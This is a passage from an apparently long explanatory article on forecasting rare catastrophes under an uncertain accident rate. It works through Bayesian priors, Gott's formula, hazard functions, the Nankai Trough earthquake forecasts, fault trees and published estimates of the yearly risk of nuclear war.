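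Although the mean wait is infinite, the mean *rate* is finite and is the right figure for next year. It equals a/b, which is 1 in 81 per year under the uniform prior and 1 in 162 under the Jeffreys prior. At rate λ, the chance of an accident in a short period *t* is almost exactly λt, so averaging over all plausible rates gives the mean rate multiplied by *t*. Under the Jeffreys prior, the mean rate is 0.617% per year and the exact chance of an accident next year is 0.612%.

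The mean wait cannot be converted into a rate in the same way. When the rate is known, the mean wait equals the return period, which is one divided by the rate. When the rate is uncertain, the two can differ. Here, one divided by the mean rate is 81 or 162 years, but the mean wait is infinite, and taking its reciprocal would wrongly give a rate of zero.

Compounding the mean rate over a long period also overstates the risk. A constant rate of 1 in 162 a year gives a 46% chance of an accident within a century, but the correct chance under the Jeffreys prior is 33%. For the uniform prior, compounding gives 71% instead of 55%. The error is small over ten years, when compounding gives 6.0% instead of 5.7% under the Jeffreys prior.

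Compounding goes wrong because it uses the same rate for every year of the century. After *t* more quiet years, the mean rate would be a/(b + t). Under the Jeffreys prior, it would fall from 1 in 162 today to 1 in 262 after 50 more quiet years and 1 in 362 after 100. For the first accident to happen in 2100, every year before it must have been quiet, and by then the forecaster would have good reason to think the rate lower. Using the falling rates gives a 33% chance of an accident within the century.

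The error from compounding the average rate grows with the period. For the earlier forecaster, unsure whether the warehouse explosion rate is 3.9% or 0.1% per year, the chance of 200 years without an explosion is 41%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Compounding the average rate gives only 1.8%. The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in the discount rates that economists use to value future benefits. According to *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017), he showed that someone unsure which constant rate is right should discount the far-distant future at the lowest of the possible rates. Ord points out that the mathematics is identical for uncertain accident rates.

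The online article *Time to nuclear Armageddon* takes several published estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war and calculates the risk over 70 years, treating each yearly rate as constant. An estimate of 1.4% per year gives a 60% chance of war over that period. If 1.4% were instead the mean of a spread of rates with *a* = 1, the chance would be about 50%. The article says the constant-rate assumption fails for the highest estimate it lists, 7% per year, because at that rate there would have been a 99% chance of a nuclear war already.

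### A falling rate without a safer world

The predictive rate a/(b + t) falls with every quiet year, even though the forecaster assumes that the true rate is constant. High rates would probably have produced an accident by now, so each quiet year makes them less plausible. *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox* (Barlow, 1985) shows that the predictive rate falls for any prior on a constant rate, not only a gamma prior.

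*The Bus Stop Problems* (Distler, 2013) explains this with a passenger at an unfamiliar stop who does not know how often the buses run. If the passenger's prior has a shape of 2 and an exposure of 10 minutes, they expect to wait 10 minutes at first, but after 20 minutes without a bus they should expect to wait another 30. One reader remarked that a rational passenger might therefore wait for a while and then walk.

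The same effect appears when somebody combines the records of different machines. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, Proschan studied air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet airliners. In the combined data, the failure rate seemed to fall as the time since the last failure grew. When he looked at each plane separately, he found a constant rate that differed from plane to plane. The combined rate seemed to fall because most of the long intervals came from the more reliable planes. We have only one nuclear-armed world, so we can't separate its data this way, but uncertainty about its rate has the same mathematical effect.

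Ord also shows that the predictive rate can fall while the danger rises. Suppose that the rate of accidental nuclear war has grown in proportion to the time since 1945, but the forecaster does not know how steeply. With a uniform prior on the steepness, the chance of avoiding such a war for another *t* years is (81/(81 + t))², so the chance of one next year is 2.4%. After another 81 years without one, the forecast for the following year would be 1.2%, although by assumption the danger would have doubled. The forecast would fall because the forecaster would have concluded from the long survival that the growth had been slow all along. However, Ord finds that the heavy tail disappears if the danger grows exponentially.

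A falling forecast is therefore not evidence that safety measures have worked. To support that claim, a forecaster needs evidence of a change in the hazard itself, such as fewer weapons on high alert or a more reliable warning system.

### Gott's formula

The uniform prior gives the same forecast as a formula that the astrophysicist Richard Gott published in 1993 for predicting how long anything will last. If something has lasted *T* years, Gott puts the chance that it will last at least *Y* times as long again at

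1/(1 + Y).

After 81 years without an accidental nuclear war, the chance of another *t* years without one is 81/(81 + *t*). This is the Lomax formula with *a* = 1 and *b* = 81. It gives a median wait of 81 more years and a 95% range from two to about 3,160 years.

Gott reached the formula by assuming that an observer has no reason to think they have arrived at a special moment in a thing's lifetime, and so is equally likely to be at any point in it. He did not mention accident rates. There is a 50% chance that the observer is in the first half of the lifetime, in which case the thing will last at least as long again. Gott first used this reasoning at the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after its construction. According to Ord, he predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years, the middle half of the formula's range. The Wall fell 20 years later.

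Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that this reasoning does not justify a prediction once the observer knows how old the thing is. About half of dogs picked without regard to age will be in the first half of their lives, but this does not give a particular old dog a 50% chance of reaching twice its present age. In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not reach twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's formula, taking all six bets would have brought him an average profit of $3,000. Caves would have won every bet, but Gott declined them, saying that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list.

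Gott's successful tests are compatible with this criticism. Ord reports that 44 Broadway plays were running on the day Gott's paper appeared, and that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the 95% range. Such a test measures how often the formula is right across a mixed group. Ord shows that if someone applied the formula to every person in every year of life, its median would be too high in half the cases and too low in the other half. It would still greatly underestimate how long an infant has left to live and overestimate how long a 90-year-old has.

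Caves accepts Gott's formula, 1/(1 + Y), only when no natural time scale is identifiable, which in his analysis requires a prior density proportional to 1/T² for the total duration *T*. The uniform prior on rates implies exactly this density, because averaging λ·exp(−λT) over all rates gives 1/T², so its agreement with Gott is not independent support for it. The Jeffreys prior has no built-in time scale either, but it gives the square root of Gott's fraction. A forecaster who knows nothing about time scales therefore still has to choose between a median of 81 years under the uniform prior and 243 years under the Jeffreys prior.

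Most forecasters know something more, and for them the formula can be a bad guide even to a repeated event. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs baseball team had not won the World Series for almost a century. Caves calculates that Gott's rule gave them only a 50% chance of winning in the next 99 years. The number of teams in the competition was more informative than the length of the Cubs' wait. If all 30 major-league teams had the same chance each season, the Cubs' chance of winning in those 99 years would have been 96.5%. They won in 2016.

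### What each summary is good for

"The expected date" of an accident can refer to the mean, the median or the most likely date. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that anyone who wants a single number should either say which of these they want or tell the forecaster how they will score the answer. The mean minimises the average squared error, while the median minimises the average absolute error. In the paper's simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knows the process and always gives the true mean. An uninformed forecaster always predicts a price of 0.05, far below the usual level, yet has a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

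The *mean wait* is useful when long waits matter in proportion to their length. An operator with hundreds of similar machines, each with a known constant failure rate, can use it to plan replacements. For a catastrophe that has never happened, an infinite mean gives no guidance about when to prepare, because the mean can be infinite even when the chance of an accident in the next decade is 11%.

The *mode*, or most likely moment, is even less useful because it is always now, whether the median is 81 years or 81,000, just as under the constant-rate model. It is also hard to check whether a forecaster has reported the mode honestly. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) cites proofs that, for a broad class of continuous distributions with a single peak, no scoring method always gives the true mode the best average score.

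The *median* is the time by which an accident becomes more likely than not. It is a reasonable single figure if the forecaster also gives the spread. Even when the mean is infinite, the median remains the best guess under absolute error. Every guess then has an infinite average error, but the average difference between the errors of two guesses is finite, and by that measure no guess is better than the median. Its weakness is that people may mistake it for a predicted date. Under the uniform prior, a median of 81 years leaves a 20% chance of an accident within the next 20 years.

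Percentiles show how wide the forecast is. Under the uniform prior, the 10th percentile is 9 years and the 90th is 729 years. The upper end is less trustworthy than the lower. Ord warns against relying on extreme percentiles, because something nobody has modelled may cut off the longest waits. The Jeffreys prior's 90th percentile of 8,019 years holds only if the hazard stays the same for longer than writing has existed.

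The *probability by a date* suits most decisions because governments and companies usually have to plan for a fixed period. It does not depend on what happens after that date, so the infinite tail cannot distort it. It also makes disagreements easier to see. Someone planning for the next ten years can read the two priors as chances of 11% and 5.7%, and ask whether their plan would be worthwhile at both.

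If a calculation requires an average wait, the forecaster can use the *capped mean*, which counts every wait longer than a chosen horizon as equal to that horizon. It is the area under the survival curve up to the cap. For the uniform prior and a cap of *H* years, this is

b·ln(1 + H/b).

With 81 quiet years and a 100-year cap, it gives 81·ln(181/81), or about 65 years. This is the average number of years before the first accident within the coming century, counting a century without an accident as 100. It would suit someone valuing a bridge that has a design life of 100 years and that the accident would destroy. The capped mean depends heavily on the horizon:

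| Cap | Capped mean, uniform prior | Capped mean, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 65 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 years | 210 years | 430 years |
| 10,000 years | 391 years | 1,645 years |
| 1 million years | 763 years | about 17,800 years |

The 65-year figure is lower than the median of 81 years because the cap shortens every wait of more than a century. If the figure were reported without the cap, it would look like a forecast that the accident will happen in about 65 years, even though the same model gives a 55% chance of a longer wait.

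## Does a long quiet period mean that the accident is overdue?

An accident can be overdue only if the danger grows with the time since the last one. Under the constant-rate model, the danger stays the same. After *s* quiet years, the chance of *t* more is exp(−λ(s + t)) / exp(−λs) = exp(−λt), which does not depend on *s*. If warehouse explosions happen once every 50 years on average, the chance of one in the next year is about 2%, whether the last explosion was yesterday or a century ago. Quiet years change the forecast only if the forecaster has to estimate the rate from them, and in that case they make an accident look less likely.

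For every other process, the time since the last accident matters. The *hazard* is the rate at which the next accident occurs at a given moment, given that it hasn't happened yet. It rises during a quiet period if the conditions for an accident build up, as strain does along an earthquake fault. It falls if accidents come in clusters, because a long quiet period suggests that the latest cluster is over.

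### When a longer wait means a longer wait to come

Let S(t) be the chance that the interval between two accidents lasts longer than *t* years. After *s* quiet years, the mean further wait is the area under S(t) beyond *s*, divided by S(s). Sornette and Knopoff use this formula in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake* to show that a long quiet period shortens the expected further wait if the tail of S(t) falls faster than an exponential, and lengthens it if the tail falls more slowly. If the intervals are exponentially distributed, the quiet period doesn't change the expected further wait.

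The Weibull distribution, S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)ᵐ), covers both cases. Its hazard rises if *m* is above 1, stays constant if *m* is 1 and falls if *m* is below 1. In this table the average interval is always 50 years, and each cell gives the chance of an accident in the next year and the average remaining wait.

| Quiet years so far | Rising hazard (m = 2) | Constant hazard (m = 1) | Falling hazard (m = ½) |
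|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03%, 50 years | 2.0%, 50 years | 18%, 50 years |
| 50 | 3.1%, 23 years | 2.0%, 50 years | 1.4%, 121 years |
| 100 | 6.1%, 14 years | 2.0%, 50 years | 1.0%, 150 years |

The mixture of short and long intervals explains the seemingly paradoxical right-hand column. With *m* = ½, half of all intervals last less than 12 years, and a few very long ones raise the average to 50 years. After 50 quiet years, the forecaster knows that the present interval is one of the long ones.

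The answer can also change during the wait. Sornette and Knopoff find that with lognormal intervals, which other seismologists had used for earthquakes, the expected remaining wait first shrinks and then grows. They warn that a finite record cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on intervals longer than any observed. For example, if no interval is shorter than a year and the chance of one lasting more than *t* years is 1/t³, the mean remaining wait after 90 quiet years is 45 years. If intervals of more than 100 years are impossible, the mean remaining wait is less than five years. A record of short intervals would fit both assumptions about equally well.

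Solar flares are a real example of a falling hazard. Hees, Nayak and Straka (2018) fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the waits between strong flares in a NASA record from the 1980s, and it fitted far better than a constant rate. In their model, the longer the sun has been quiet, the longer the remaining wait for the next strong flare is likely to be.

Clustering does not always have this effect. Mathieu, Mendel and colleagues (2026), in *Models for temporal clustering of extreme events*, compare two explanations for why winter storms cluster over western Europe. One is that the waits between storms have a heavy tail, so the hazard keeps falling during a quiet period. The other is that storms come in groups that arrive at a constant rate, so once a group has clearly ended, further quiet days do not change the forecast. Combining the two explanations described the storms better at many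 places.

### The Nankai Trough forecast

Japan's Earthquake Research Committee, a government panel, assumes that the hazard of most of the great earthquakes it forecasts rises with the time since the last one. Off Tokachi in northern Japan, the average interval is 80 years and the last earthquake was about 22 years ago. The committee puts the chance of another in the next ten years at 0.9%, whereas a constant rate would give 12%. Off nearby Nemuro, the average interval is 65 years and the last earthquake was about 53 years ago. The committee puts the ten-year chance there at around 30%, whereas a constant rate would give 14%.

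Its best-known forecast is for the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench off Japan's Pacific coast. Earthquakes of magnitude 8 to 9 have struck there at least nine times since 684, most recently in 1946. The committee used to publish one main figure for the chance of another within 30 years, which rose from 60–70% in 2013 to "around 80%" in January 2025. On 26 September 2025 it replaced this figure with two ranges, "60 to 90% or more" and, from a second model, 20 to 50%. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), an official overview, explains both calculations.

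The old figure came from the *time-predictable model*, which assumes that strain builds up at a steady rate and that an earthquake strikes when the strain reaches a fixed limit. A larger earthquake releases more strain, so the next one comes later. The model measures an earthquake's size by how far it raised the ground at Murotsu harbour in the city of Muroto. By the committee's revised estimates, the ground rose 1.83 metres in 1707 and 1.13 metres in 1854, followed by 147 and 91 quiet years respectively. Both work out at about 80 years per metre. The 1946 earthquake raised the harbour by 1.02 metres, which would put the next one about 82 years later, around 2028.

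This proportion rests on only two intervals, and the uplift figures come from old documents. A 2024 study by Hashimoto and colleagues put error margins on the 1707 figure, which prompted the revision. The committee now gives the 1707 and 1854 figures a standard deviation of about half a metre each. Changing the 1707 figure alone by up to that much shifts the simple prediction from 2028 to anywhere between 2010 and 2060.

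According to Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), some critics also asked whether using a special model for this one trench had inflated the estimated probability of an earthquake there. The old method was also inconsistent, because it took an interval that depended on the size of the last earthquake and put it into a formula that assumes every earthquake is the same size.

The new version of the uplift model lets strain accumulate irregularly and treats the uplift figures as uncertain. The committee ran the calculation 100,000 times and reported the range that holds 70% of the results as "60 to 90% or more". It included "or more" because it uses those words for any probability of 94.5% or higher.

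The second model uses only the dates of past earthquakes and ignores uplift. Seismologists call it the *Brownian passage time* model, and the committee already uses it for other trenches. It assumes that strain builds up with random ups and downs until it reaches a fixed limit, when an earthquake returns it to the same starting level. The committee used the six earthquakes since 1361 because it believes that the record has missed none since then. The five intervals range from 91 to 147 years and average 117. In 2013 this model gave a probability of 10 to 30%, but the committee put that result in the explanatory notes and did not update it each year.

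The committee's annual update of 14 January 2026, *長期評価による地震発生確率値の更新について* (Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, 2026), left both 30-year ranges unchanged. The last column of this table shows the probabilities that a constant rate of one earthquake every 117 years would give.

| Period from January 2026 | Uplift model | Dates-only model | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | nearly 0 to 40% | 0.2 to 10% | 8% |
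| 20 years | 20 to 80% | 7 to 30% | 16% |
| 30 years | 60 to 90% or more | 20 to 50% | 23% |
| 40 years | 80 to 90% or more | 40 to 70% | 29% |
| 50 years | around 90% or more | 60 to 90% | 35% |

With each model's central values, the Brownian formula gives about a 39% chance of an earthquake within 30 years for the dates-only model and about 77% for the uplift model. Most of this gap comes from the average interval, which is 117.4 years in the dates-only model and 96.5 years in the uplift model. The present quiet period, about 80 years, is shorter than both averages.

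The record supports a rising hazard. If the rate were constant, five intervals would be this similar in length only about one time in 500. However, that figure depends on counting the 1605 earthquake, which may have been of a different type. Without it, there are four intervals, and a constant rate would produce four this similar about one time in 20. In a draft of the revision, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion also acknowledged that similar earthquakes do not necessarily recur in the same area every 100 to 200 years, although seismologists used to think they did.

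Tokyo Weekender reported that Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, called the discrepancy between the two estimates "extremely confusing" for citizens and asked the government for a clearer explanation. Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname, feared that the wider range would make people less careful about preparing. Officials in Wakayama also feared confusion, and those in Kochi said they would probably focus on the higher figure.

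The committee replied that science could not show which model was better. It had moved the lower range into the main text partly because experts and members of parliament had asked why it was missing. But it advised officials who need a number to stress the higher range, on the principle of acting when in doubt. It added that existing disaster plans remain valid because this range still includes 80%. It also said that both results belong in its top danger category, although that category starts at 26% and the lower range is 20 to 50%.

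Stressing the higher range may be sensible for evacuation planning, but doing so is not evidence for the uplift model. Science Japan warns against merging the two ranges into "20 to 90%". A forecaster who needs one probability can instead take a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. Equal weights on the central values give about 58%.

Rounding in the annual updates can also make a small rise in probability look like news. When the Nankai figure changed from "70 to 80%" to "around 80%" in January 2025, the Japan Meteorological Agency's *長期評価の地震発生確率値について* (2025) explained that the calculated probability had risen by only about one point and that the rest of the change came from rounding. A year later, the 30-year probability off Nemuro rose from 84% to 85%, which rounding turned into a change from "around 80%" to "around 90%". Jiji Press reported it under the headline *Megaquake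 Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct* (2026).

In July 2026, South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026) still gave the committee's main Nankai figure as 60 to 90% or higher. Later that month, the newspaper's *Japan’s deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* (2026) reported on a seabed study that found the zone where the two plates are locked together to be far less fixed than scientists had believed. This is a problem for both models, since each assumes that strain builds up at a steady average rate.

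### When the rate itself changes

The danger can also change for reasons unrelated to the time since the last accident, such as growing traffic, ageing equipment or new safety rules. The only change to the constant-rate model is that the rate now depends on the calendar date. The chance of no accident during a period is then exp(−Λ), where Λ is the sum of the yearly rates over that period. For example, if the country keeps building warehouses and the yearly rate of explosions grows by 3% a year from 2%, Λ for the next 30 years is 0.97. The chance of at least one explosion in that time is 62%, compared with 45% at a constant 2%.

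A changing accident rate can be mistaken for a hazard that falls as a quiet period lengthens. Ausloos and Lambiotte, in *Time-evolving distribution of time lags between commercial airline disasters*, studied 841 crashes from 1920 to 2002. Taken together, the intervals between crashes had a heavy tail, which would suggest a falling hazard. They then split the record into stretches of 20 crashes and assumed a constant rate within each. This reproduced the heavy tail, because most of the long intervals came from the early years of aviation, when there was roughly one crash a year, compared with about two a month by the end. *Heavy-tailed distributions in fatal traffic accidents* (2009) examined a shorter period, 1978 to 2007, and found that the intervals between plane accidents were exponential even without adjusting for a changing rate.

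Forecasters usually deal with growing traffic by using a rate per flight or per reactor. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, do this for nuclear accidents that cost at least $20 million. They assume that the number of accidents in year *t* follows a Poisson distribution with mean λₜvₜ, where vₜ is the number of reactors in operation, and let the rate per reactor follow a trend:

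λₜ = exp(β₀ + β₁t).

A negative β₁ means that the accident rate per reactor falls by the same percentage each year. The researchers found a clear fall since the 1970s, but separate trends before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident fitted the data better than a single trend. The decline after Chernobyl was not statistically significant. They recommended estimating the current rate at 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one accident a year worldwide. An average since 1970 would have overstated the current rate.

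Some nuclear experts object that such statistics are meaningless because the industry changes its reactors after every serious accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for example, led to control-room simulators for individual plants. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers find stable patterns even though their customers learn from accidents too. This answer is reasonable for events that happen about once a year, but less so for meltdowns, because each may follow a different set of reforms.

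If a reform works quickly, the rate may drop in a single step. Statisticians call the date of the drop a *change point*, and their standard example is British coal mining. Between March 1851 and March 1962, 191 mining accidents killed at least ten people each, an average of 1.7 a year. *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation* (2017) finds that the rate fell from about three a year to about one around 1887, when a new Coal Mines Regulation Act came in. After that date, anyone who used the average for the whole record would have thought disasters overdue too often. The chance of two years without a disaster is 3% at a rate of 1.7 a year, but 14% at one a year.

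The date does not prove that the Act caused the fall. *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018) mentions other suggested causes, including falling productivity and the founding of the Miners' Federation in 1889, and notes that a more precise analysis would have to adjust for the size of the industry. The change may also have been gradual. *Variational Inference for Gaussian Process Modulated Poisson Processes* (2014) fits a smooth curve to nearly the same data and finds a decline throughout 1870–1890, which also included an earlier safety Act, in 1872.

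### Accidents caused by people and machines

An earthquake releases the strain that caused it, and the strain then starts to build again. Most industrial accidents don't reset the risk in this way. If one of a country's 100 fertiliser warehouses explodes, the wiring in the other 99 is as old as it was before. If each warehouse's hazard is proportional to its age, the national rate of explosions doubles when the average age goes from 20 years to 40, regardless of when the last explosion happened. An inspector worried about wear should therefore check the age of the equipment.

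The airline data suggest that such accidents resemble a constant-rate process whose rate drifts as traffic and safety change. Those data come from hundreds of crashes, but there is very little evidence for catastrophes. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts only three to five reactor-core accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count separately. The accidents happened on three occasions, in 1979, 1986 and 2011, so the intervals were 7 and 25 years. If the rate were constant, there would be a 44% chance of one interval being at least 3.6 times as long as the other, as happened here. A rising or falling hazard could also easily have produced these dates.

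A reform might make the years after an accident safer, and the hazard might then rise again as people forget. This would resemble the build-up of strain, but two intervals are too few to test this. Nuclear war may be closer to the clustered case, if crises like the one in 1962 account for as much of the risk as Hellman estimates. Accidental nuclear war has never happened, so there are no completed intervals from which to calculate that one is overdue.

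## Can near misses and fault trees replace a missing accident record?

Accidental nuclear war has never happened, but false alarms and crises that might have led to it have happened many times. Forecasters can use these incidents to break the accident into steps, estimate how likely each step is, and multiply. This gives a rate even for an accident that has never happened. But the last steps, which turn an incident into a catastrophe, have usually never happened either, so their probabilities are partly guesses.

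### A small fault tree

Engineers draw the steps as a *fault tree*, a diagram that builds the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the failures that would cause it. Suppose that electrical faults start 1.5 fires a year in the country's fertiliser warehouses, and forklift trucks start another 0.5. Either cause is enough, so the tree joins them with an OR gate, which adds the rates to give two fires a year. A fire leads to an explosion only if the sprinklers fail and the fire brigade also fails to put it out. An AND gate multiplies these probabilities. If each safeguard fails one time in ten, the rate of explosions is

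(1.5 + 0.5) × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 per year,

or one every 50 years. A few years of fire reports and sprinkler tests could supply these numbers, so nobody would have to wait for an explosion.

The multiplication is valid only if the sprinklers and the brigade fail independently. Suppose both draw on the same water main, which is dry 2% of the time. Each safeguard still fails in one fire out of ten, so testing them separately would give the same results as before. But both fail whenever the main is dry, and each fails independently 8.2% of the time when it isn't. The chance that both fail is therefore 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082², or 2.7% instead of 1%, and explosions happen every 19 years on average instead of every 50.

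A shared cause of failure also makes extra safeguards less useful. Adding a third safeguard with the same one-in-ten failure rate would lengthen the return period from 50 years to 500 if the safeguards failed independently, but only from 19 years to 24 if all three relied on the same main.

Safeguards can also be more or less likely to be out of service when an incident occurs than at other times. Reactor analysts calculate a *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the fuel, by multiplying the rate of initiating incidents by the share that get past the reactor's protections. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, point out that analysts usually replace this share with the fraction of time that the protections are out of service. If maintenance crews switch the warehouse sprinklers off 10% of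 the time, and their welding makes a fire five times as likely, the sprinklers will be off during 36% of fires. Wortman and colleagues conclude that published core damage frequencies are too low. The estimate would be too high if crews worked only when the warehouse was empty and fires were less likely, so the direction of the error depends on how the plant operates.

The method works best when there is evidence for every step. The Concorde crash of July 2000 happened in four steps: a tyre burst on runway debris, the burst ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the plane down. Hellman notes that Concorde tyres had already been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and that more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Analysts could have estimated the probabilities of the other two steps from fires on other aircraft.

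### Four models of nuclear war

Hellman applied the method to nuclear deterrence in 2008, using a single path to war, a crisis over Cuba. He explains the calculation in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students. He found three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, of which one did, in 1962. He then assumed a 10% to 50% chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for escalation from there to full-scale war. The lowest and highest results are

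3/50 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02% per year and 3/50 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% per year.

The number of possible triggers cancels out, because the first two factors would still have given one crisis in 50 years if Hellman had found ten. The rest of the result comes from his two ranges. For the 10% to 50% chance of nuclear use, he drew on the recollections of people who took part in the Cuban crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about one in 100. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because American officials did not know at the time that Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes or that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons. Using 1% instead of 10% would have lowered the bottom of his final range to 0.002% per year. Hellman describes that range as a lower bound because it leaves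 out every other path to war, but this holds only if the inputs are right.

His later estimate of about 1% per year comes from ruling out higher and lower values. He considers 10% per year too high because the world has survived for 66 years. He considers 0.1% too low because one major crisis every 66 years means about 15 in a thousand years. He thinks at least one of those would probably lead to war. The argument against 0.1% again depends on the chance of war in each crisis. If that chance is 10%, the probability of at least one war in 15 crises is 79%, but at Bundy's 1% it is 14%.

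The rate can also change quickly. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the risk of nuclear war to a game of Russian roulette that the world played once every 15 years before the invasion of Ukraine and once a year during the war. With a six-chamber revolver, the annual risk would rise from about 1% to about 17%.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a full fault tree for one kind of accidental war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. An alarm has to pass through several levels. In the American system, a signal from one type of sensor prompts a conference of duty officers, which happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the attack, a higher-level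 conference follows. Two of these took place in each of three years in that period, and none in the other four. If the warning still looks credible, the president has to decide, before the missiles would arrive, whether to launch. In the model, an alarm from only one type of sensor can also reach the president during a crisis if nobody can explain it in time.

There was almost no data for the last steps of the model. The paper identifies only one false alarm that led a leader to consider an immediate launch, in 1995, when Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket. President Yeltsin did not launch. Because a false alarm has never led to a launch, the model starts with a uniform prior for the probability that it would. Updating that prior on Yeltsin's single refusal gives an average launch probability of one in three. The paper acknowledges that the shortcomings of its approach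 may be most obvious at this step.

They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from its range. The mean probability of war was 2% per year and the median was 0.9%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the mean fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

The tree also lets them compare safety measures. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. These comparisons can be useful even if the overall rate is wrong, because errors that change both estimates by the same proportion cancel out.

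Spencer Graves uses a much simpler model in *Time to nuclear Armageddon*. He counts only two major crises, the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, which gives one finished interval of 21 years. The next interval had lasted 36 years and was still running when he wrote in 2019. One finished interval in 57 years of exposure gives a mean of 57 years between crises. Graves assumes each crisis has roughly a 45% chance of leading to war, and reports an 11% chance of war within 40 years.

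His own inputs imply about 24%. The code that accompanies a 2025 rerun of *Time to nuclear Armageddon* shows the likely reason. To simulate the wait for a war, it adds up random values of the *mean* interval between crises instead of the intervals themselves, many of which are much shorter than the mean. The shortest wait in a million simulated histories was almost five years, even though a war could start at any time under a constant rate. The rerun gives a median wait of 243 years, but simulating the intervals correctly would give about 140.

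Baum, who also worked on the 2013 model, later led a broader study, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018). It describes 14 ways a nuclear war could start and lists 60 historical incidents, including the one actual nuclear war, in 1945. It doesn't estimate a probability, because historians disagree about how close the incidents came to war and any estimate would involve a lot of guesswork. The count of incidents isn't a frequency either, because Baum and his colleagues searched more thoroughly for some kinds of incident than for others.

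The table converts the other estimates into waiting times, treating each yearly figure as a constant rate.

| Estimate | Chance of war per year | Median wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008, low end | 0.02% | 3,500 years | 5,000 years |
| Hellman, 2008, high end | 0.5% | 140 years | 200 years |
| Hellman, later estimate | 1% | 69 years | 100 years |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | 0.9% | 77 years | 110 years |
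| Barrett and colleagues, mean | 2% | 35 years | 50 years |
| *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, from its inputs | 0.8% | 88 years | 127 years |

Several of these figures are close to 1%, but their agreement is weak confirmation because each model relies heavily on the Cuban crisis, and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. The estimates also cover different events. Hellman's 1% includes deliberate wars, whereas the 0.9% covers only false alarms between two countries.

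The two rows for Barrett and colleagues come from the same distribution. Its mean is twice its median because some combinations of inputs give very high risks. As with any uncertain rate, the mean gives the right risk for next year, but compounding it over decades overstates the risk. A gamma distribution with a shape of ½ and an exposure of 25 years has almost the same mean, median and upper limit as theirs. It gives a median wait of 75 years and an infinite mean wait, whereas a constant rate of 2% a year would give a median wait of 35 years.

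The paper compares its result with the 37 quiet years from 1975 to 2012 only to check whether they rule it out. By its test, those years reject only averages above 8% per year. Quiet years can also improve the estimate. Updating the gamma distribution on the 51 quiet years since 1975 lowers its mean from 2% to 0.7% per year. This somewhat overstates their effect, because the model's inputs already use part of the same record.

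### A median of 19 years

*RiskyMAD* (Loewe, 2026), a self-published paper, gives the most alarming of the recent forecasts, with a median wait of about 19 years for an accidental nuclear winter. In its model, the world is at ordinary risk, in a nuclear crisis, or in a nuclear winter from which it cannot return. Crises arise once every ten years and one in three ends in catastrophe, so the rate of catastrophe is constant at about 1/30 per year. That implies a median wait of 21 years and a mean of 30. The paper's figures of 19 and 33 years differ because they come from only 40 simulated histories.

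The result therefore depends on the crisis rate and the chance that a crisis is fatal. Loewe gets the rate by dividing four incidents by the 40 years of the Cold War, although two of the incidents happened within weeks of each other in late 1983. Including the years since 1989, which the paper mentions but leaves out of its main estimate, nearly halves the rate and raises the median to 40 years. The one-in-three chance comes from a theory that crises end in one of three ways, only one of them fatal. The paper acknowledges that it assumes the three are equally likely. With the original crisis rate and a one-in-ten chance, the median would be about 70 years.

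The absence of a catastrophe since 1945 is also evidence against the forecast. If a rate with a median wait of 19 years had applied since then, the chance of 81 years without a catastrophe would have been about 5%. At the model's exact rate it would have been 7%, compared with 44% at a rate of 1% per year. The record therefore favours the 1% rate by more than six to one, though it doesn't disprove the forecast.

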